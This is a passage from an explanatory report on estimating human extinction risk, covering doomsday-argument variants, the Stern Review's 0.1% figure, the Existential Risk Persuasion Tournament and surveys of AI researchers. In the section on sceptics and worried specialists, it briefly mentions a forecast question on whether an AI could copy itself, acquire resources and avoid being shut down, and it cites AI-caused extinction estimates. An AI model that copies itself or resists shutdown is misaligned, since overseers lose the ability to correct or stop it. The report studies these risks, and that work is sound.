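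0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 98%

The result depends on the starting probability, but it takes a very low one to resist the shift.

| Probability of the small total before considering birth rank | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

At today's rate of about 140 million births a year, humanity would reach a total of 200 billion people in about 1,000 years. The example makes the conclusion look more precise than it is because it leaves out every total in between. Someone who also considered a total of two trillion, for instance, would assign some of the probability to it.

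Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, considers the whole range of totals. If *r* people have been born so far, he calculates that the chance of fewer than *B* further births is

*B* ÷ (*B* + *r*)

This is Gott's rule applied to births. Simpson took *r* to be about 100 billion, give or take a factor of three, and assumed the birth rate stays at 140 million a year. He estimated a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.2% a year, and a 50% chance that humanity survives another 700 years.

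Over 300 years, 42 billion people would be born, so if *r* is exactly 100 billion, the risk is 42 ÷ 142, or about 30%. A constant risk of 0.2% a year would give 45% over the same period. Simpson's yearly risk falls with time, because each further century of survival makes an early end less likely.

The formula limits the number of future people, not the number of years. If people lived much longer and had fewer children, humanity could last longer without exceeding the limit. Simpson notes that this reasoning fails if we should treat ourselves as random moments of experience instead of random people, since a longer life contains more moments.

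### Years, births and reference classes

Gott's rule gives a 0.15% risk of extinction over 300 years when applied to the age of our species, and 30% when applied to the number of births. The estimates differ about 200-fold because the population has grown so much. At today's birth rate, the 100 billion births so far would take only about 700 years, so another three centuries would add a large fraction to that total.

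The table applies the same rule to several other ways of measuring the past.

| Measure of the past | Total so far | Chance that it ends within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.015% |
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.15% |
| Years of civilisation | 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Births of *Homo sapiens* | 100 billion | 30% |
| Years since the first nuclear explosion | 81 | 79% |

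There is some reason to count births rather than years. More people live in crowded centuries, so a random person is more likely to live in one than a random moment is to fall in one. Gott himself makes this point when he explains why we live at a time of high population. But if we are random people, we aren't at a random moment in our species' history, and his range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years loses its basis.

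Critics commonly object that the whole approach depends on the choice of reference class. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes the choice between all humans, all mammals and only philosophers as arbitrary. Neal, a critic of the doomsday argument, writes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that changing the class could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. If our descendants put computers in their brains before they settle the galaxy, they may no longer belong to our class, and then the argument would not count against their settling it.

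Simpson replies that having several reference classes is harmless. He was born at about 56° north, and he could use the number of people born south of him in Scotland, Britain or Europe to estimate how many were born north of him in the same region. Each estimate would be reasonable for that region. But he rules out picking a landmark because it is close. The invention of nuclear weapons is a recent landmark, and we can't see the ones just ahead of us, so dating history from 1945 makes the end seem unfairly near.

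Brewer, Lewis and Goodman also call the problem only apparent in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). A wider class gives a person a higher birth rank and a more optimistic forecast, but the forecast is for the wider class. The estimates in the table differ partly because they forecast different things. The 79% figure for the nuclear age, for example, is not an estimate of extinction risk even if one accepts the landmark, because the nuclear age could end through disarmament.

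That explanation is incomplete. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of *Homo*, and 300 years is too short for us to evolve into another, so the end of the species and the end of the genus are the same event over that period. Yet the rule gives this event a probability of 0.15% in one row and 0.015% in another. Brewer and colleagues would avoid the contradiction by analysing both totals together, but this requires a prior for how the totals are related.

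Olum gives another hard case, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, self-sampling makes heads about 99% likely. If they don't, heads is still 50% likely. Here both calculations are about the same event, heads, but its probability depends on whether you could have been a chimpanzee.

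### The self-indication assumption

Another objection is that, even if we are random observers, each of us is more likely to exist if the total population is larger, so your existence is evidence for a larger total. This view is called the self-indication assumption. On this view, in the example with two totals, you are 1,000 times as likely to exist if the total is 200 trillion people than if it is 200 billion. This exactly cancels the factor of 1,000 from your birth rank, so if you started with a 5% probability of an early end, it stays at 5%.

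Olum illustrates the disagreement with another coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom start with a 50% probability of heads and raise it to 99% after learning the room number, because a low number would be surprising if there were 1,000 rooms. Olum starts at 1%, because 1,000 of the 1,010 possible people would exist only if the coin landed tails. He raises this to 50% after learning the room number.

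Olum compares this with two ways of choosing subjects for an experiment. If the experimenter draws all her subjects at random from a large pool, being chosen is evidence that she needed many of them, and Olum's answer is right. If she guarantees you a place beforehand, being chosen isn't evidence of how many she needed, and Leslie and Bostrom are right. Olum argues that our existence is more like the random draw, since nobody had a guaranteed place in the world. Everyone in the random draw can also reason in the same way, but not everyone can be guaranteed a place.

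Rejecting the self-indication assumption has strange consequences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a nearby star will explode and cause great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly plans to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. An explosion would then lead to a much larger total population, so our low birth rank would be evidence that the star will not explode. The same reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded but its light had not yet reached us. Bostrom has argued that this is less absurd than it looks, but Olum takes it as a sign that the doomsday argument is mistaken.

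Accepting the assumption is also awkward. Bostrom imagines two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers. Physicists propose an experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the assumption already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

Olum would agree with the philosopher if the theories really were equally likely before counting observers. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would remove the advantage larger universes get from having more observers. This could undermine his case, because applying the same penalty to longer human histories would cancel the benefit of their larger populations and restore the doomsday shift.

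*The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the doomsday argument is presumptuous too, but in the opposite direction, because it produces great confidence about a distant future nobody has observed. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument needs another way to do so.

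Neal proposed using the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. This probability rises with the number of people, which cancels the doomsday argument's shift toward smaller totals. Brewer and colleagues object that this leads back to the presumptuous philosopher problem. With priors that spread probability evenly across orders of magnitude, a prisoner who had never seen the sky could use Neal's method to conclude from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets. They accept the shift toward smaller totals but describe it as mild.

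Neal also argues that, by the logic of the doomsday argument, the last person alive should conclude that few humans came before them. Brewer and colleagues reply that unusual data can mislead any statistical method, and that a real last survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past.

### Other civilisations

If the universe contains many civilisations, a random observer is more likely to belong to a large one than a small one. In the doomsday argument, this cancels the effect of a low birth rank, much as the self-indication assumption does. It works even for people who reject that assumption, because all the observers actually exist.

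Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) show in *Universal Doomsday* that a weaker version of the argument still holds. If most civilisations grew enormous, nearly all observers would live late in the history of an enormous civilisation. We don't, which suggests that few civilisations grow enormous and that ours probably won't.

In their model, a civilisation either dies out early or grows to *R* times the size. If a fraction *f* of civilisations grow large, the chance that a random observer finds themselves at an early stage, as we do, is

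1 ÷ (1 + *f*(*R* − 1))

Suppose *R* is a million. If half of all civilisations grow large, the probability of our being in such an early position is about 1 in 500,000. If only one in a million does, the probability is about one half. Gerig and colleagues treated every value of *f* as equally likely at the outset, which gives humanity a 50% chance of growing large. Taking our early position into account lowers that chance to about 7%. Starting from the same 50%, the traditional argument would lower it to about one in a million.

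Their results are much more pessimistic if civilisations must survive several independent threats. The table uses their formula with *R* set to a million and every survival rate for each threat equally likely at the outset.

| Number of threats | Chance of growing large before considering our position | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.02% |

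When the number of threats, *n*, is small, the last column is roughly *n*! ÷ (ln *R*)^*n*, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

Nobody knows how many threats there are, so Gerig and colleagues also gave the number a probability distribution. They compared two distributions, both with an average of about three threats per civilisation, and assumed that half of civilisations survive each threat. Before considering our position in history, the chance of growing large is nearly the same under both. But after considering it, with *R* at a billion, the chance is about 2% under one distribution and 4 in a million under the other. The difference comes from how much probability each distribution gives to a very large number of threats, and hardly anyone could claim to know that probability.

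None of these figures is an estimate of the risk over the next 300 years, because a civilisation that never leaves its home planet is classed as short-lived in the model even if it lasts for many thousands of years. Accepting the self-indication assumption would cancel the result completely, and Gerig and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about whether to accept it.

Simpson claims that his own forecast still holds under the assumption, because a large number of observers could live in many small civilisations instead of a few large ones. He compares civilisations to urns of numbered balls. Suppose there are a million balls, and someone draws one numbered 20. If each urn holds 20 balls, there are 50,000 urns, each containing one ball with that number. If each urn holds 1,000, there are only 1,000 such balls. Drawing a 20 is therefore 50 times as likely if the urns are small.

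But this holds the total number of balls constant. If there are 1,000 urns whether they are large or small, there are 1,000 balls numbered 20 either way, and the self-indication assumption removes any preference for small urns. Simpson's forecast therefore requires the total number of observers in the universe to be unrelated to how large civilisations typically grow. It is at least as natural to suppose that the number of civilisations is unrelated to their size, since their number depends on how often intelligent life evolves and their size on what happens to it afterwards.

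### Use as a prior

Beard and colleagues rate doomsday arguments as easy to use, but give them the lowest mark for rigour, handling of uncertainty and practical usefulness. They still think these arguments can help in choosing a prior. The prior matters more than usual for human extinction because there is so little evidence to correct it.

One person might apply Gott's rule to the age of our species and estimate a 0.15% risk of extinction over 300 years, while another might apply it to births and estimate 30%. To move from 0.15% to 30%, the first person would need evidence about 285 times as likely if humanity will die out in that time as if it won't. Studies of smaller disasters rarely provide evidence that strong.

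Carter and Leslie's version of the doomsday argument adjusts an earlier estimate of humanity's chance of survival, so someone has to judge the dangers first. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will then leave that estimate unchanged.

The disagreement over which prior to use is a case of deep uncertainty. People who agree on every fact about human history can still disagree about whether to count years or births, who belongs in the reference class, and whether our existence is evidence of a large population. Better fossils might show that *Homo sapiens* is 315,000 years old instead of 200,000, which would lower the 300-year risk under Gott's rule from 0.15% to about 0.10%, but they would not settle these questions.

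## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

Most published figures for the total risk are personal judgements: someone weighs the fossil record, the fitted curves, the multi-step arguments and anything else that seems relevant, then names a probability. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6.

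The table compares these figures with the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its last column converts each one to a 300-year estimate, assuming a constant yearly rate.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Same rate over 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Human extinction | 30% over 500 years | 19% |
| Rees | End of present civilisation | 50% by 2100 | 88% |
| Oxford conference | Human extinction | 19% by 2100 | 50% |
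| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 42% |
| Tournament specialists | Human extinction | 6% by 2100 | 21% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction | 1% by 2100 | 4% |

The last column shows the constant yearly risk that would produce each estimate, though none of these people forecast a constant rate. Leslie's 30% implies a lower yearly risk than Ord's 1 in 6 because it covers a period five times as long. The Oxford conference participants and the tournament specialists considered nearly the same event over nearly the same period, but their medians differ by a factor of three.

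More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He gives another 1 in 30 to unforeseen man-made dangers, 1 in 50 to the remaining foreseen ones, and about 1 in 10,000 to all natural hazards combined. Ord warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

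Nobody can model an unforeseen danger, but leaving such dangers out of an estimate would amount to giving them a probability of zero. Lists of hazards change over time. In 2008 the Oxford respondents thought weapons made with molecular nanotechnology were as likely as AI to cause human extinction, at 5% each. Ord's list, published 12 years later, has no separate entry for them.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

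One widely quoted figure for extinction risk, 0.1% a year, began as an assumption in an economic model rather than an estimate of the risk. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government, which had to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with benefits spread over centuries. Stern thought that people's welfare should count equally whenever they live, but he allowed for the possibility that future people will never exist by assuming a 0.1% chance each year that humanity comes to an end.

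At a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or 90.5%. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation repeated the 0.1% figure in a report on catastrophic risks as if Stern had estimated it, and press coverage reported it as a 9.5% chance of human extinction within 100 years.

Stern remarked that a risk of almost 10% per century seemed high, since humanity could hardly have lasted so long at that rate. Its chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 10^87. Modern weapons could have raised the risk to that level, 0.1% a year, but Stern did not try to find out whether they had.

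### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, planned the tournament in 2021. Many people were quoting Ord's figures at the time, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that these were one person's forecasts across several fields. He and Tetlock wanted to know how a large group would answer one set of carefully defined questions.

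The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Other accounts reverse these numbers, but the difference is too small to matter for the results. About 500 people applied to take part as specialists, and research assistants checked their expertise. More of those selected worked on AI than on climate change, and only about ten worked on nuclear weapons.

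The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the teams so that superforecasters and specialists worked together, and they revised their forecasts again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

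Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. The organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

For short-range questions, the organisers set aside money to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they say 50% or 90%.

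A small payment in 2100 is not much of an incentive, and nobody could collect one after human extinction. For long-range questions, the organisers therefore also used reciprocal scoring, in which they asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the specialists would say and scored them on those predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that under the right rules, which must prevent collusion and lazy guessing, a forecaster's best strategy is still to look for the true answer, because the other skilled forecasters will be doing the same.

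Karger described an experiment that supports reciprocal scoring. Of 1,500 members of the public, 500 forecast short-range events without reward, 500 earned rewards for accuracy, and 500 earned rewards for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. But the experiment could only use questions whose answers would soon be known. If skilled forecasters share a mistake about the year 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards everyone for repeating it. The tournament's headline figures come mostly from the ordinary, unrewarded question about what participants themselves believed.

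### What the two groups forecast

The superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6% cover extinction from every cause. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%.

The hazard that superforecasters rated most threatening depended on whether they were forecasting catastrophe or extinction. Hadshar reports that they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%). They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

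A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that superforecasters and Ord rank nuclear war and engineered pathogens in opposite order. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction and engineered pathogens 0.01%, a ratio of about seven to one. Ord's figures make engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone choosing which hazard to work on would reach opposite conclusions depending on whose figures they used.

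The confidence intervals around the medians are fairly narrow. For total extinction risk, the top of the interval was two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. But these intervals show only how precisely the tournament measured the median participant's opinion. They would shrink further with thousands more participants, even if everyone was wrong by a factor of 100.

The participants were also not a random sample. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried specialists may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend their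 time reducing the danger. These effects bias the results in different directions by unknown amounts.

### How little the debate changed

The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would lead the specialists and superforecasters to converge on good estimates. *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which the specialists would supply knowledge and the superforecasters would supply skill at prediction.

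Forecasts changed most clearly on AI. Before any discussion, superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 6%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, since participants were also following the news.

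Some of the arguments made no progress. Karger recalls specialists who based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then.

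Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it hard to explain why forecasts moved so little if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly about distant events, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

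The ordinary short-range forecasts also have a less critical explanation. Karger noted in his interview that an exponential curve looks almost flat at first. Suppose some measure of AI progress stands at 1 today. One person expects it to rise by 1 every year, and another expects it to double every year. Both predict 2 for next year, but for ten years from now the first predicts 11 and the second predicts 1,024. People with very different models of the future can therefore agree about the next year or two, and their scores for those years won't show who is right.

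Participants who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient. A debate about one technology can't easily change a belief this general.

### Sceptics and worried specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

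For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

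Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it did. If it didn't, they would lower it only to about 0.09%. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

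The sceptics and the worried group started from different assumptions about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. This disagreement is very different from statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.

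The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the death of half of humanity, or a severe fall in well-being. Much of their dispute was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

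If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly rate, it would imply about a 10% risk over 300 years. That figure covers a broader set of outcomes than their 0.12%, so the two can't be compared directly, but someone who heard only the estimate for 2100 would probably think the sceptics were far less worried than they are. Some of them said that even a 1% risk was high.

### Surveys of AI researchers

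Larger surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will match human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several. One by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016, found roughly a 50% probability of this happening by mid-century. Katja Grace and colleagues reported a median date of 2061 in a 2018 paper and 2047 in their 2023 survey.

Researchers may have chosen an earlier date because they had learned from rapid progress, or they may have been repeating an old habit. The review cites a finding that people have long tended to expect human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years, and 2047 was 24 years away at the time of the 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether the researchers had good reasons for the change.

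The 2023 survey, in which more than 2,700 researchers took part, also asked about extinction. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents considered only the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second median should not be higher than the first. The wording of the question must have affected the answers, unless the two groups happened to hold different views.

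The 2026 review also warns about selection, since researchers who worry about a question may be more willing to answer it. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel of AI experts repeatedly, so a change in the median is more likely to reflect people changing their minds than a change in who replied. A stable panel can still be wrong, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone an expert on how governments would respond to a dangerous one or how difficult it would be to kill everyone.

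### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from an experiment the organisers ran alongside the tournament. They asked 912 college graduates from the general public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6%. Karger first wondered whether the tournament had taught the organisers anything they couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet.

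The organisers then showed people from the same sample examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for human extinction was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, compared with 2% before.

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
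|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen or thought of. Examples such as lightning could pull answers down. Percentages could pull them up, because people rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

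The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately, by giving some people percentages with very rare examples and others "1 in X" with common ones. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several people just chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" without having a particular probability in mind.

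Knowing the probability of a comparable event can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a useful guide to stings because both are rare accidents with good records, but nobody knows which events are similarly useful guides to human extinction.

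The organisers didn't try the "1 in X" format on the superforecasters or specialists. An institute employee expected it to affect them less, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most specialists already had views on the subject. A critic replied that an effect 1,000 times smaller than the public's could still greatly change the result. If the format lowered the specialists' 6% by a factor of only 100, their median would be 0.06%.

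Previous estimates may also have anchored participants' forecasts. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%, and some participants adapted Carlsmith's six-step model with their own numbers. titotal describes how a well-known person's guess can become the moderate position in a community as others defer to it. Similar figures from surveys of that community then provide little independent support for the estimate.

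### Accuracy so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, all about near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public.

But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating current trends. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, and none that it beat extrapolation.

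Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
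| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave the actual outcome of each question two to four times the probability that the other group did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models would affect all four, so the real advantage is probably much smaller.

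It is also evidence about the speed of AI progress, not directly about extinction. In the 2023 project, sceptics and worried specialists agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 100.

Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes from specialists and 320,000 from superforecasters. Neither group was consistently too cautious or too bold about new technology in general.

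The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it did not.

Reciprocal scoring had seemed to favour the optimists, since the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every kind of risk. This would be stronger evidence if those participants' long-range forecasts had also proved more accurate, but it is too early to know whether they will.

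### Forecasts over decades

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually had answers within two years. *Is it so much to ask*, an online essay by someone who would normally accept a forecasting site's combined predictions, finds no reliable forecast of existential risk. It cites Luke Muehlhauser's literature review, which concluded that there is no good data on long-range forecasting and that nobody knows whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasts.

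Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also doubt that anyone can forecast very far ahead. They say earlier tournaments suggest that the most useful forecasters will be those who revise their short-range forecasts quickly, not those with a detailed vision of the distant future. They argue that such forecasters would still be very useful, because even if they can only predict one to five years ahead, they might notice an early warning in time for governments to act.

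This supports using forecasts of warning signs, but not relying on an estimate for 2100, still less one for the next 300 years. A warning sign also helps only if someone has correctly identified what leads to the catastrophe. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that questions anyone can check soon may have little to do with extinction, while the most relevant ones may take decades to settle.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the dispute over the headline estimates either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then and the specialists gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to one. Someone who started equally confident in both groups would end up about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

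A group can build a track record on rare events only by forecasting many of them. If 1,000 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen, and a forecaster who had said 6% each time would look badly wrong. Human extinction can happen at most once. The institute is therefore testing how people handle small probabilities on questions with known answers, such as deaths from lightning and bee stings. This can show which question formats work best for those questions, but applying the result to extinction requires assuming that people make the same mistakes when there are no past cases to learn from.

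### Are the numbers worth using?

titotal thinks that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them. Someone who is asked for the population of Tanzania can at least rule out a trillion, and also ten, and will probably land within a few orders of magnitude. A probability has no such limits, because an event can have a one in a million chance or one in a trillion. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' answers about extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

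Caution doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about whether a higher or lower estimate is the cautious one. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years. Trying to be humble, he gives an eruption a 5% chance, which is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

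Some forecasters are willing to give very small probabilities when they think these are justified. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction by 2030, though their willingness to give such a small number does not show that it was right.

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that people who refuse to give them still rely on forecasts. A government that spends money on preventing pandemics, or decides not to, is acting on some belief about how likely they are. Karger points out that participants in US congressional debates about AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. In a podcast interview, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, and put the chance at "maybe like 15%". Without the number, a listener might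 have assumed she meant something far below 1%.

Karger compares the tournament with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. Those surveys help people track how opinion changes and see where they disagree with it. But inflation figures come out every month, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes and users can learn how far to trust them. Extinction forecasts lack this regular feedback, so the comparison supports recording what people believe about extinction but gives little reason to expect those beliefs to be accurate.

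This defence leaves out the risk that people will mistake a guess for a measurement, as they did with Stern's 0.1%. titotal accepts that a made-up number can sometimes be better than none, but insists that everyone should track which results came from data and which from guesses. Ranges can help if they are wide enough to cover the variation caused by question wording and by who was asked. For the public survey, such a range would run from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is too wide to be useful in almost any calculation.

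People who disagree about the probability can still agree about what to do. When the organisers asked how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, or assign 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

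In other cases the choice of forecast changes the answer. When the economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's estimates to study whether scientific research does more good than harm, his results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' figures or the specialists'. Karger thinks the estimates are most useful for checking whether a conclusion holds at both 0.3% and 3%. If it does, nobody has to decide which group to trust, and he advises people whose conclusions change between the two to be less confident in them.

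## From yearly risk to survival over centuries

The tournament's forecasts stop at 2100. Extending them to 300 years requires a yearly rate, and the evidence leaves that rate uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Calculating survival from the average of the plausible rates works well over a decade but gives a badly wrong answer over centuries.

### Averaging over an unknown rate

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and four values seem equally likely. The chance of surviving is then the average of the four chances in the table.

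| Yearly risk | Survival over 300 years | Survival over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | practically zero |
| **Average of the four chances** | **69%** | **45%** |
| Chance at the average rate (0.28% a year) | 43% | 0.02% |

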